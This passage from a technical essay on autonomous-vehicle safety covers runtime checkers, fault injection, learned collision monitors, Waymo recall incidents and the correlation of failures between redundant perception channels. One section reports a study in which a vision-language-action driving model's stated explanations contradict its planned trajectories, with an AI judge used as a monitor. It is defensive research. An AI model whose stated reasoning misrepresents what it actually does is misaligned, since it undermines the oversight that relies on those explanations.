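The false intervention rate f has to be very low, because almost all proposals are safe. For example, a hypothetical planner might make ten proposals per second, or 36,000 per hour, with one dangerous proposal every 100 hours. If f is 0.1%, the checker wrongly rejects 36 proposals per hour, or 3,600 for every dangerous one. Consecutive proposals are similar, so these errors would cluster into fewer episodes, but passengers would still notice them. A low m is weak evidence of a good checker unless f is also known, because a checker that rejects every proposal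 also rejects all the dangerous ones.

### Four causes of a miss

| Cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong perception | The object list omits the pedestrian beside the van | Delete or move objects before the checker reads the list |
| Wrong assumption | The road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 6 | Let grip, delays or other road users go beyond the assumed limits |
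| Missing rule | The road ahead is under water and no rule covers water | Inject hazards chosen by people who did not write the rules |
| Late intervention | The checker rejects the trajectory when the car can no longer stop | Simulate the fallback from the moment of rejection |

A tester can find the cause or causes of a miss by replaying it. If the checker intervenes in time when given the correct object list, perception caused the miss. If it intervenes only after the tester also enters the true grip and the true behaviour of other people, an assumption was wrong. If it still accepts the trajectory, a rule is missing.

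### A danger outside the rules

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, injected faulty high-level commands into a simulated highway car. The commands made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of its travel budget. None of these necessarily causes a collision. They tested six configurations on 108 faulty trips each:

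| Configuration | Missions completed | Faults detected | Restricted-area violations per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 44% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Simplex checker, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Look-ahead checker, driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Standard collision-avoidance method | 40% | 0% | 0.41 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 0.29 |
| Look-ahead checker, driving safety and mission rules | 73% | 59% | 0.15 |

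The completion rates have margins of 8 or 9 percentage points. The three checkers limited to driving safety had no rules about missions, so they predictably detected nothing. This result still shows that a checker can work exactly as designed and accept every command that sends the car into a closed area.

The checker that looked only at the current state detected 41% of the faults, but the car completed no more missions with it than without a checker, because it intervened too late. Detection rate alone was also a poor basis for choosing how far ahead a checker should look. When Tsai and Hariri extended the look-ahead from one step to four, the share of future failures detected fell from 97% to 86%, but completed missions rose from 52% to 72%.

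Tsai and Hariri also analysed 30 trips that failed even with the best checker. The fallback, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane, had taken over in all 30. In 24 of them, the car also broke a driving-safety limit. Better detection alone would not have prevented most of these failures, because the fallback was too weak.

On trips without injected faults, the checker rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands. The rate varied with the look-ahead, but in no clear pattern. All the completion rates in that test are multiples of one sixth, which suggests as few as six trips per setting, so f remains uncertain.

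In a smaller trial of 36 trips per configuration, a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning completed 28% of missions on its own and 75% with the mission checker. The rule-based planner also reached 75% with the checker, which is some evidence that the checker's benefit does not depend on the type of planner.

### A guard around an end-to-end model

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) added a guard with five rules to TransFuser v6, an end-to-end driving model, without retraining it. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. The guard replaces an unsafe throttle, brake or steering command with the nearest one that all the rules allow.

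Most of the rules convert a distance into a speed. If the car can brake at a and has distance d left, the highest speed from which it can stop is

v_stop = √(2ad).

With 10 metres left and braking of 5 m/s², v_stop is 10 m/s. If the car is travelling faster than this, the guard limits the throttle or applies the brakes in proportion to the excess. The obstacle rule applies only to objects within a corridor around the planned path, so that the guard does not brake for every parked car.

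The test used Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short routes in the open-source simulator CARLA. Each pair stages the same hazard on the same road, once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones. With three runs per route, the results were:

| Result | Model alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Clean completion, unfamiliar objects | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Clean completion, familiar objects | 93.3% | 92.3% |
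| Collisions with pedestrians | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collisions with vehicles | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard prevented roughly half the collisions with pedestrians and fixed objects. The paper's reported 15% gain in completion rate is relative and corresponds to 10.6 percentage points. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues took the completion rates for the model alone from a public leaderboard instead of running it again, so part of the gain could come from differences between the two set-ups. If the collision rates refer to 300 runs, vehicle collisions fell from 14 to 10, which could easily be chance. The drop in collisions with fixed objects, from 45 to 23, is more convincing.

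The guard takes its object detections and map of the scene from the model it supervises, so it inherits many of the model's perception errors. A separate radar check reduces this problem because it responds to any solid object, whether or not the model recognises it. In one run, it stopped the car in front of a painted wall that the model had treated as open road.

False interventions mostly delayed the car. On familiar routes, the benchmark's driving score, which combines progress with penalties, fell from 90.2 to 86.7. On another benchmark, clean completions fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. When the planner steered into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car, because it cannot plan a different route. The benchmark counts this as a timeout, but on a real road, stopping there could be dangerous.

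### Searching for what a monitor misses

Injected faults show only the misses that the tester thought of. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, searched for others automatically. Their monitor is a small neural network that predicts whether the car will collide within three seconds. It reads the messages that perception, prediction, planning and control exchange inside Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The search works much like falsification, but looks for errors by the monitor instead of crashes:

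1. Train the monitor on an initial set of simulated runs.
2. Score each run by the average difference between the predicted risk and what happened.
3. Pick an earlier run at random. If the monitor's errors on similar runs are large or vary a lot, create a new scenario close to it. Otherwise, draw one from the whole range.
4. After every 20 new runs, retrain the monitor and recalculate all the scores.

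The tests used a highway where other cars cut in and an intersection where cars cross the automated car's path. With the alarm threshold set for false alarms on 5% of safe frames, the initial monitor caught 49% of the dangerous frames on the highway and 65% at the intersection. After six hours of searching and retraining, it caught 56% and 75%. The retrained monitor caught 31% and 48% of the dangerous frames it had originally missed, compared with 14% and 39% when six hours of random scenarios replaced the search. The search is therefore a better use of simulation time than random sampling, though the monitor still missed many dangerous frames.

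The false alarms look much worse when counted per run instead of per frame. The last column follows from the precision that Cheng, Briand and Xie report for the initial monitor:

| Scenario | Target for false alarms per frame | Collision runs with an alarm | Safe runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 5% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Highway | 1% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Intersection | 5% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
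| Intersection | 1% | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |

A highway run lasted about 22 seconds on average. At the 5% setting, a car that braked for every alarm would have braked unnecessarily in most safe runs. The perfect detection rate on the highway also overstates the monitor's performance, because any alarm during a run counts as a detection, even one long before the danger. The median first alarm came 4.2 seconds before the collision, outside the three-second window the monitor was meant to predict.

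Rule-based alarms did worse. At the 5% setting, an alarm based on RSS caught none of the dangerous frames on the highway and 2% at the intersection. An alarm based on time to collision also caught none on the highway, but caught 35% at the intersection. These results suggest that distance rules for a few kinds of encounter are poor general predictors of a crash. They do not disprove the RSS theorem, because the simulated car did not follow RSS and the dangerous frames include collisions that other drivers caused. The EvoEye monitor, however, is a learned component without a proof, and the tests covered only two scenarios in one simulator.

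### Comparing a model's stated reasoning with its trajectory

Some recent end-to-end models, called vision-language-action models, generate a short explanation of each trajectory. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether a monitor could use this text as a specification. In one case, the explanation from Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 described a lane change, but the planned trajectory was a left turn into the kerb.

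They collected 150 pairs of explanations and trajectories and labelled them by hand. In 50 pairs, the explanation was unreliable, usually because it described something that wasn't there, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. In 26 of the other 100, the trajectory contradicted the explanation. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched their explanation.

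The monitor uses another AI model to judge whether the text and the trajectory agree. Given only raw coordinates, the judge often mistook a bend in the road for a lane change. With positions relative to the lane, the best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, found 21 of the 26 contradictions and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs, down from 15 with raw coordinates.

As a safety monitor, this version flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories and 18 of the 91 safe ones. With so few unsafe cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 40% to 97%. In a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, it flagged 7. The evaluation left out the pairs with unreliable explanations, which contained another 8 unsafe trajectories. Yu and colleagues identified these explanations by hand, but a car would have to do so itself.

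Speed is another obstacle, because the driving model makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds. One judge took about 4 seconds per plan and another took about 30. A faster one took about 0.1 seconds but raised false alarms on 38 of the 91 safe trajectories. Yu and colleagues did not time Claude Opus 5.5.

The text also can't serve as an independent check on perception, because the same model produces both the text and the trajectory. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, it may output "keep lane" and a trajectory that stays in the lane, and the monitor will detect no contradiction.

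### Detecting unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise when perception may be wrong. It looks for inputs unlike the training data, where a network is more likely to make mistakes. One common method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input x and then reconstructs it as g(x). After training on normal driving, it should reconstruct familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error

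s(x) = ‖x − g(x)‖²

exceeds a threshold, which engineers set so that, for example, 5% of normal inputs cause an alarm.

For comparison, Yu and colleagues ran two such detectors on camera images. They trained them on about 126,000 images and set the thresholds to give 5% false alarms. One flagged 3 of the 9 unsafe trajectories and 16 of the 91 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 18%. The other flagged none of the unsafe trajectories and 3 of the safe ones. Some of the alarms may be artefacts of the simulator, which renders distorted images when the car leaves the recorded route.

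Cheng, Briand and Xie applied the same idea to Apollo's internal messages. At the 5% setting, the detector caught 11% of the dangerous frames on the highway and 23% at the intersection. On the highway, 5.7% of its alarms were on dangerous frames, compared with 3.8% of all frames being dangerous, so it was little better than chance. At the 1% setting, it caught 1.5% of the dangerous frames on the highway and 7% at the intersection.

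These detectors were simple baselines, and newer ones may do better. Neither study directly measured how often these detectors catch perception errors. Even so, their false alarms limit how a car can respond. At ten frames per second, a 5% false alarm rate means 1,800 false alarms per hour. Allowing only one in ten hours would require a rate of one in 360,000 frames, and detection was already very poor at one in 100. At these error rates, an alarm could justify a slightly longer following distance or saving the data for engineers, but not an emergency stop.

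Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting perception errors, because a car may handle a strange vehicle correctly or overlook a pedestrian in an ordinary scene. Even a perfect novelty detector would not raise an alarm for the van that hides a pedestrian, because the van looks completely normal.

### Flooded roads

Three sets of incidents with Waymo vehicles show similar problems on public roads. The recall reports give Waymo's own account, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has so far published only preliminary facts. None of the recall and investigation documents cited here describes what Waymo's onboard trajectory-checking software did in these incidents. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it accepted the trajectories or intervened too late, and the causes suggested below are inferred from what the cars did.

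On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's account in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop.

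The report does not give a cause, but since the car detected the water, perception does not seem to have been the main problem. More likely, a rule requiring a stop was missing, or the software treated slowing down as enough. A test with injected proposals could have exposed this behaviour if it had included a trajectory through deep water, labelled as dangerous.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted when and where its cars drive in conditions that make flooding on faster roads more likely. As of 11 May, a final remedy was still under development, according to NHTSA's letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The restriction narrows the ODD but does not change how a car responds to water. It relies on weather information and maps to predict where floods will occur, so a burst water main on a dry day could still produce the same situation.

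### Stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around it, close to students who were getting off (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo explained the behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The software could then wrongly infer that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car would drive on.

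RSS avoids this kind of conflict because none of its rules can require a car to move. The feature for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before the release, so a test of that feature alone might have passed. Testers need to repeat the full set of injected proposals after every release, including those that change other parts of the software.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. It linked 12 citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions. Its chief safety officer said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this area (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025). But the Austin school district said Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the update (CBS News,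 *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

Preliminary facts from a later incident in Austin suggest a different weakness. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no collision.

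The car's initial stop was correct, but the wrong remote answer removed that protection. A checker could treat a remote answer as one piece of evidence and keep the car stopped while the car's cameras detect a stop arm or flashing lights. If the camera evidence is inconclusive, the car could ask a second worker or wait for the bus to leave, though some of that waiting would be unnecessary. Testers can inject wrong remote answers just as they inject dangerous trajectories. The preliminary facts do not include the output of the car's perception system.

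On 6 November 2026, the regulator opened a recall query, which investigates whether the 2025 remedy was adequate but is not a finding that it failed. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quoted the regulator's statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that the query covers 2,895 vehicles.

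Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A violation also leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it. Calculating the rate of missed interventions would also require the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, which Waymo gave in neither its recall report nor its reply. Without that number, outsiders cannot verify the claim that the cars do better than human drivers.

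### A child between queued cars

The Santa Monica collision raises the question of what an envelope should assume about people the car cannot see. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) adds preliminary details to Waymo's account. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane near the school. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was driving at 17 mph before it braked and hit her. The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or published an impact speed.

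The earlier speed cap for hidden pedestrians depends heavily on the assumed speed of the child. Suppose the car passes the queue with 2 metres of clearance, responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The limit is 22 mph if a hidden child may walk out at 1.5 m/s, 13 mph at 2 m/s, and about 4.5 mph at 3 m/s, which is a gentle run. A car at 17 mph would therefore satisfy a rule written for walking children but break one that allows for running.

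A developer could apply the stricter assumption only where children are likely, such as beside queues of cars outside a school at drop-off time. The posted speed limit does not reliably show where those places are, because the risk from a line of cars dropping off children does not end at the edge of the 15 mph zone. Even then, the car would crawl past many queues where nobody steps out, and each of those slowdowns would count as a false intervention.

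Another option is to limit the severity of a collision instead of trying to rule it out. If a child appears d metres ahead of a car driving at speed v, the impact speed is

v_impact = √[v² − 2b(d − vρ)],

where b is the braking and ρ the response time. The formula applies if the car has started to brake but cannot stop within d. With the same braking and response time as before and a child who appears 8 metres ahead, a car driving at 17 mph hits her at about 6 mph, close to the figure Waymo gave. At 15 mph, it stops just before reaching her. At the posted limit of 25 mph, it hits her at about 22 mph. The distance of 8 metres is an assumption, and the calculation does not reconstruct the collision, but it shows how much a small reduction in speed can matter. A rule of this kind would still need someone to decide what impact speed is acceptable.

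## Measuring what a second, different channel adds

A safety envelope does little for a pedestrian who is in plain view but missing from the car's list of objects. A second perception channel can help if it detects people the first one misses. Its value depends on how often the two channels fail together.

### The joint failure probability

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss a pedestrian with probability p. Let X be 1 when the camera channel misses and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the same for the lidar channel. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Both channels miss when XY = 1, so

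P(both miss) = p² + Cov(X, Y).

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Each standard deviation here is √[p(1 − p)], which makes the covariance ρp(1 − p). The result is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If ρ is 0, the failures are independent. If it is 1, the channels always fail on the same occasions. For channels that each miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000, the formula gives:

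| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Improvement on one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million | 5,000 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 990,000 | 99 times |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 times |

A correlation of only 0.1 cuts the improvement from 10,000 to 10. Dividing the formula by p gives the probability that the lidar channel misses a pedestrian whom the camera channel has already missed. This probability is p + ρ(1 − p), which is almost exactly ρ when p is small. At ρ = 0.1, the lidar channel misses one in ten of the people whom the camera missed. The improvement therefore can't exceed about 1/ρ, even if both channels become far more reliable.

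The correlation can mislead if the channels are not equally good. If one misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the other misses 1 in 100, ρ cannot exceed about 0.1. At that value, the weaker channel misses every pedestrian the better one misses, so it adds nothing. An engineer should therefore also report what share of each channel's misses the other channel repeats.

The formula covers only missed objects. A car that brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle will also brake for false alarms from either one. How the car should respond when the channels disagree is a separate design problem.

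### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers faced the same question with conventional programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and a voter selects the majority output. Reliability calculations for this method assumed that the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

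In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at two US universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the acceptance test would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

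Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. Even if all 27 had failed independently on 1% of inputs, which is worse than any of them did, the chance of eight failing on the same input anywhere in the million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000. Ganssle, who writes a blog on embedded systems, quotes the experimenters' conclusion that they could reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

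Most of the programmers had only a few months of work experience, so professionals might have made fewer mistakes. But professionals also make the same mistakes as each other. Knight and Leveson cite a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

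*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes the main finding as robust and replicated by other experiments. It compares Knight and Leveson's data with data from a programming competition with thousands of entrants, and concludes that a second program usually makes failure 10 to 100 times less likely. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.01 to 0.1. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new experiments now that language models can write many versions cheaply. Versions written by a single model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

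### Why separate work leads to the same failures

Knight and Leveson's students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a model that explains how shared difficulty leads to shared failures. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of an input x, meaning the probability that a separately developed program fails on it. Two such programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, written E, gives

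P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what independence would give. The variance, Var(θ), is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 is hard to detect, for instance because a van hides half their body. Each channel misses one in ten of these pedestrians and detects all others, so it misses 1 in 10,000 overall. Both channels miss the same pedestrian in 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 of cases, or 1 in 100,000. This matches the table's result for ρ = 0.1, even though neither channel influences the other.

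*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* generalised this into what engineers call the Littlewood–Miller model, in which two development methods, A and B, can find different inputs hard:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If only a tenth of the pedestrians who are hard for the camera are also hard for the lidar, the joint failure probability in the example falls to 1 in a million. If the two groups do not overlap, the covariance is negative and the channels never miss the same person, which is better than independence. Diversity therefore helps most when the channels have different weaknesses. Having different developers helps much less if both teams use the same kind of sensor and network.

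Neither model gives the size of the effect in a real car. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the Eckhardt–Lee model as essentially conceptual, because its parameters are difficult to estimate. In their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) find clear evidence that diversity improves reliability but no agreement on how much, and they say the actual dependence is hard to assess.

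### Correlated errors in neural networks

An early test with neural networks came from Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or the objects in tiny colour photographs. The networks in a pair could differ in their training data, their architecture (one had an extra layer) and their initialiser, the rule for drawing the random starting weights. Each result is an average over ten runs. The shares of images that both networks got wrong follow from the reported correlations and accuracies by the formula above:

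| What differed | ρ, letters | Both wrong, letters | ρ, photos | Both wrong, photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only random elements of training | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.73 | 22% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.74 | 23% |
| Training data | 0.58 | 6.5% | 0.66 | 26% |
| All three | 0.58 | 6.5% | 0.65 | 26% |

Changing the architecture or the initialiser made almost no difference. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation, but it also reduced their accuracy, from 91% to 90% on letters and from 72% to 66% on photos. Because of this loss of accuracy, the lower correlation brought no benefit. The share of inputs that both networks got wrong stayed the same for letters and rose for photos.

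Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train the networks to fail on different images. They added a penalty to the training objective whenever one network tended towards the other's wrong answer. A moderate penalty reduced the correlation on letters from about 0.7 to 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A very strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks fell from 91% to about 72%.

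The correlation was highest for the images on which the networks were most confident. For the most confident eighth of the letters, it was close to 1, so both networks shared almost every error there. A car that relies on low confidence or disagreement as a warning would miss such errors. The high value may partly reflect ambiguous or wrongly labelled letters, and that group probably contains few errors.

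The most effective change was to give the networks different inputs. In another experiment, five networks each received images of three-dimensional digits from a different angle. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that all received the same images of letters. Each network recognised between 70% and 82% of the digits, and at least one of the five was right for 97%. If their errors had been independent, at least one would have been right for 99.9%.

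These were toy problems, and Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings do not directly apply to camera, lidar and radar. Still, the results show that separate training does not guarantee independent errors.

### Extra cameras compared with extra models

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, came closer to driving. They recorded 2,000 images from each of five forward-facing cameras on a car in the simulator CARLA, and ran object detectors on them. Since an image can contain many objects, they score each object separately with two metrics:

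- **Coverage** (Cov_OD) is 1 minus the average share of objects on which every detector is wrong.
- **Certainty** (Cer_OD) is 1 minus the average share of objects on which at least one detector is wrong.

An error can be a missed object or a false detection. Suppose an image has three objects, and both detectors find the first, only one finds the second, and neither finds the third. Coverage, the share of objects found by at least one detector, is 2/3, and certainty, the share found by both, is 1/3. Coverage is the best result that any method of combining the detectors could achieve.

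One camera with one detector had a coverage of 0.806, so it was wrong on 19.4% of objects. Nagao and Machida then added either more cameras, each 30 or 60 centimetres to the side of the central one, or more detector models that used the central camera:

| Channels | All wrong, extra cameras | All wrong, extra models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 5.0% |
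| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% |

Adding one model helped as much as adding four cameras. The comparison is somewhat biased against the cameras, because Nagao and Machida judged the side views by the objects visible from the centre, so detecting an object hidden from the centre would not count in a side camera's favour.

The two metrics also give a rough estimate of ρ. The share of objects on which both detectors are wrong is 1 − Cov_OD, and the average error rate of the two is half the sum of 1 − Cov_OD and 1 − Cer_OD. By this calculation, the correlation was about 0.75 for the same detector on two neighbouring cameras. Across the 21 pairs of seven detector models, it ranged from about 0.20 for FCOS and SSD, which have very different designs, to about 0.72 for two versions of the YOLO detector.

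Architecture therefore mattered much more here than it did for Gottschalk and colleagues, probably because their networks differed by only one layer, while these detectors work in very different ways. But even the best pair was far from independent, and its correlation would limit the improvement to about a factor of five.

High coverage also makes a gain possible but does not guarantee it. The best single model had a mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors, of 0.588. With majority voting, the best combination of four models reached only 0.609, although its coverage was 0.950. At least one model usually had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

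Nagao and Machida recommend adding a model that has low certainty in combination with the existing ones, but a model that is simply bad also lowers certainty. Their results come from one simulated town, where the advice made little difference. Adding the model it favoured to the best pair gave a coverage of 0.947, compared with 0.941 for an alternative.

### When camera, lidar and radar fail together

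Neither of these studies measured how often a real camera, lidar and radar miss the same object. Physics gives good reasons to expect a lower correlation than between two camera networks, because each sensor detects something different. It also suggests where the failures will overlap:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Weaker | Works | Works |
| Low sun | Weaker | Usually works | Works |
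| Dense fog | Weaker | Weaker | Usually works |
| Pedestrian fully hidden by a van | Blocked | Blocked | Usually blocked |
| Loss of shared power or computing | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Fog alone can make two channels miss the same pedestrian far more often than their average miss rates suggest, as an invented example shows. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 1 pedestrian in 100,000 in clear air and 1 in 100 in fog, and 1% of encounters happen in fog. Within each condition, the channels fail independently. Each channel misses about 1 pedestrian in 9,000 overall, and multiplying these two rates would predict a joint miss in about 1 encounter in 80 million. The true rate is 1 in a million, and almost all of the joint misses happen in fog.

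If the developer replaces the lidar with a radar channel that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in any weather, the joint miss rate falls to about 1 in 9 million, even though the radar misses nine times as many people as the lidar. As the Littlewood–Miller model suggests, a mediocre second channel can add more than a good one that shares the first channel's weaknesses, provided its own weaknesses are different. The developer could instead keep the lidar and exclude fog from the ODD, which would remove nearly all the joint misses in this example.

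Engineers can create common causes of failure too. If they label the lidar data by looking at camera images, both networks will learn to ignore people whom the camera did not show. An error in a shared clock, calibration or map can affect several channels at once. A single network that takes data from every sensor counts as one channel, because it has no separate outputs to compare.

Bloomfield and colleagues found an overlap of this kind in an automated golf cart. Its safety monitor used lidar to catch obstacles in the camera's blind spot, but in laboratory tests the lidar missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. The fault had not appeared in a fully virtual simulation, so a correlation measured only in simulation may be too low.

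Retraining one channel can create new failures that overlap with the other's. In another experiment, Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks on computer networks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of 170,603 test cases that it had previously got right. A retrained camera network might similarly stop detecting objects that the lidar also misses. Bloomfield and colleagues did not test this but found no evidence to rule it out.

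### Does redundancy reduce the amount of testing?

Testing perception directly would take an enormous amount of labelled data. Gottschalk and colleagues based an estimate on German roads in 2019, where there was one death for every 250 million kilometres driven:

| Assumption or result | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per death with human drivers | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
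| Distance between labelled images | 10 m | 1 m |
| Multiplier for statistical confidence | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Required improvement on human drivers | 10 times | 100 times |
| Share of the permitted risk for perception | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| **Images needed** | **1.5 trillion** | **23,000 trillion** |
| Labelling time per image | 5 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Labelling cost per image | €0.77 | €22.50 |
| **Total labelling cost** | **€1.2 trillion** | **€518,000 trillion** |

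The paper's text gives the highest cost as €51,800 trillion, but its table and the multiplication both give ten times that. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that several of the assumptions are guesses, and the cost estimates are based on people labeling every image. Even so, the lowest estimate is a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

To get around this problem, the RSS paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposes independent sensing subsystems. A dangerous error then happens only if the subsystems fail together, so a developer could validate each one separately against a much looser target, with far less data. Knight and Leveson described a similar argument for conventional software in the 1980s. Supporters of redundant programs claimed that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be.

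If two channels fail independently, each may miss an object with a probability of up to √p_tol, and the probability that both miss it will still be at most p_tol. In the low estimate of Gottschalk and colleagues, this reduces the test from 1.5 trillion images to 52 million, and a third independent channel reduces it to 1.5 million. But if two channels have a correlation of only 0.01, the test requires 37 billion images.

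The same calculation for a simpler target shows how quickly the saving disappears. Suppose the two channels together may miss at most 1 pedestrian in 100 million. A direct test of the pair needs 300 million encounters without a joint miss, by the 3.0/T rule. If the developer instead tests each channel on its own set of encounters, with no misses and 95% confidence for both results together, the totals are:

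| Correlation | Permitted miss rate per channel | Encounters for both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 74,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 7.4 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 million | 74 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 50 million | 370 million |

At a correlation of 0.5, separate testing takes longer than testing the pair directly.

The developer also has to know the correlation before relying on any row of this table. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving that it is low enough requires about as much data as the direct test. In the example, the full saving requires ρ to be no higher than about 0.0001. By their formula, establishing that takes about 270 million encounters, even if the true correlation is zero. Butler and Finelli had already raised this objection to redundant software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They added that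 subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

Camera and radar differ much more than two networks given the same letter, as supporters of the RSS proposal can fairly point out, so their correlation is probably lower. But a reduction in test data of several thousand times would require a correlation far below any measured in these studies. Gottschalk and colleagues expected at most about a tenfold reduction, based on the lowest correlations in their own experiments. A second channel that prevents nine out of ten misses would still greatly improve safety, but the channels would still need to be tested together.

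### Estimating the correlation and its error

A developer can estimate the correlation from recordings in which both channels process the same scenes:

1. Define an encounter and a miss. An encounter might be one pedestrian near the car's path, and a miss might mean that the channel has not reported the person by the last moment at which braking would prevent a collision. Counting individual images instead would treat one long failure as hundreds of separate ones.
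2. Record each channel's output before any software merges them.
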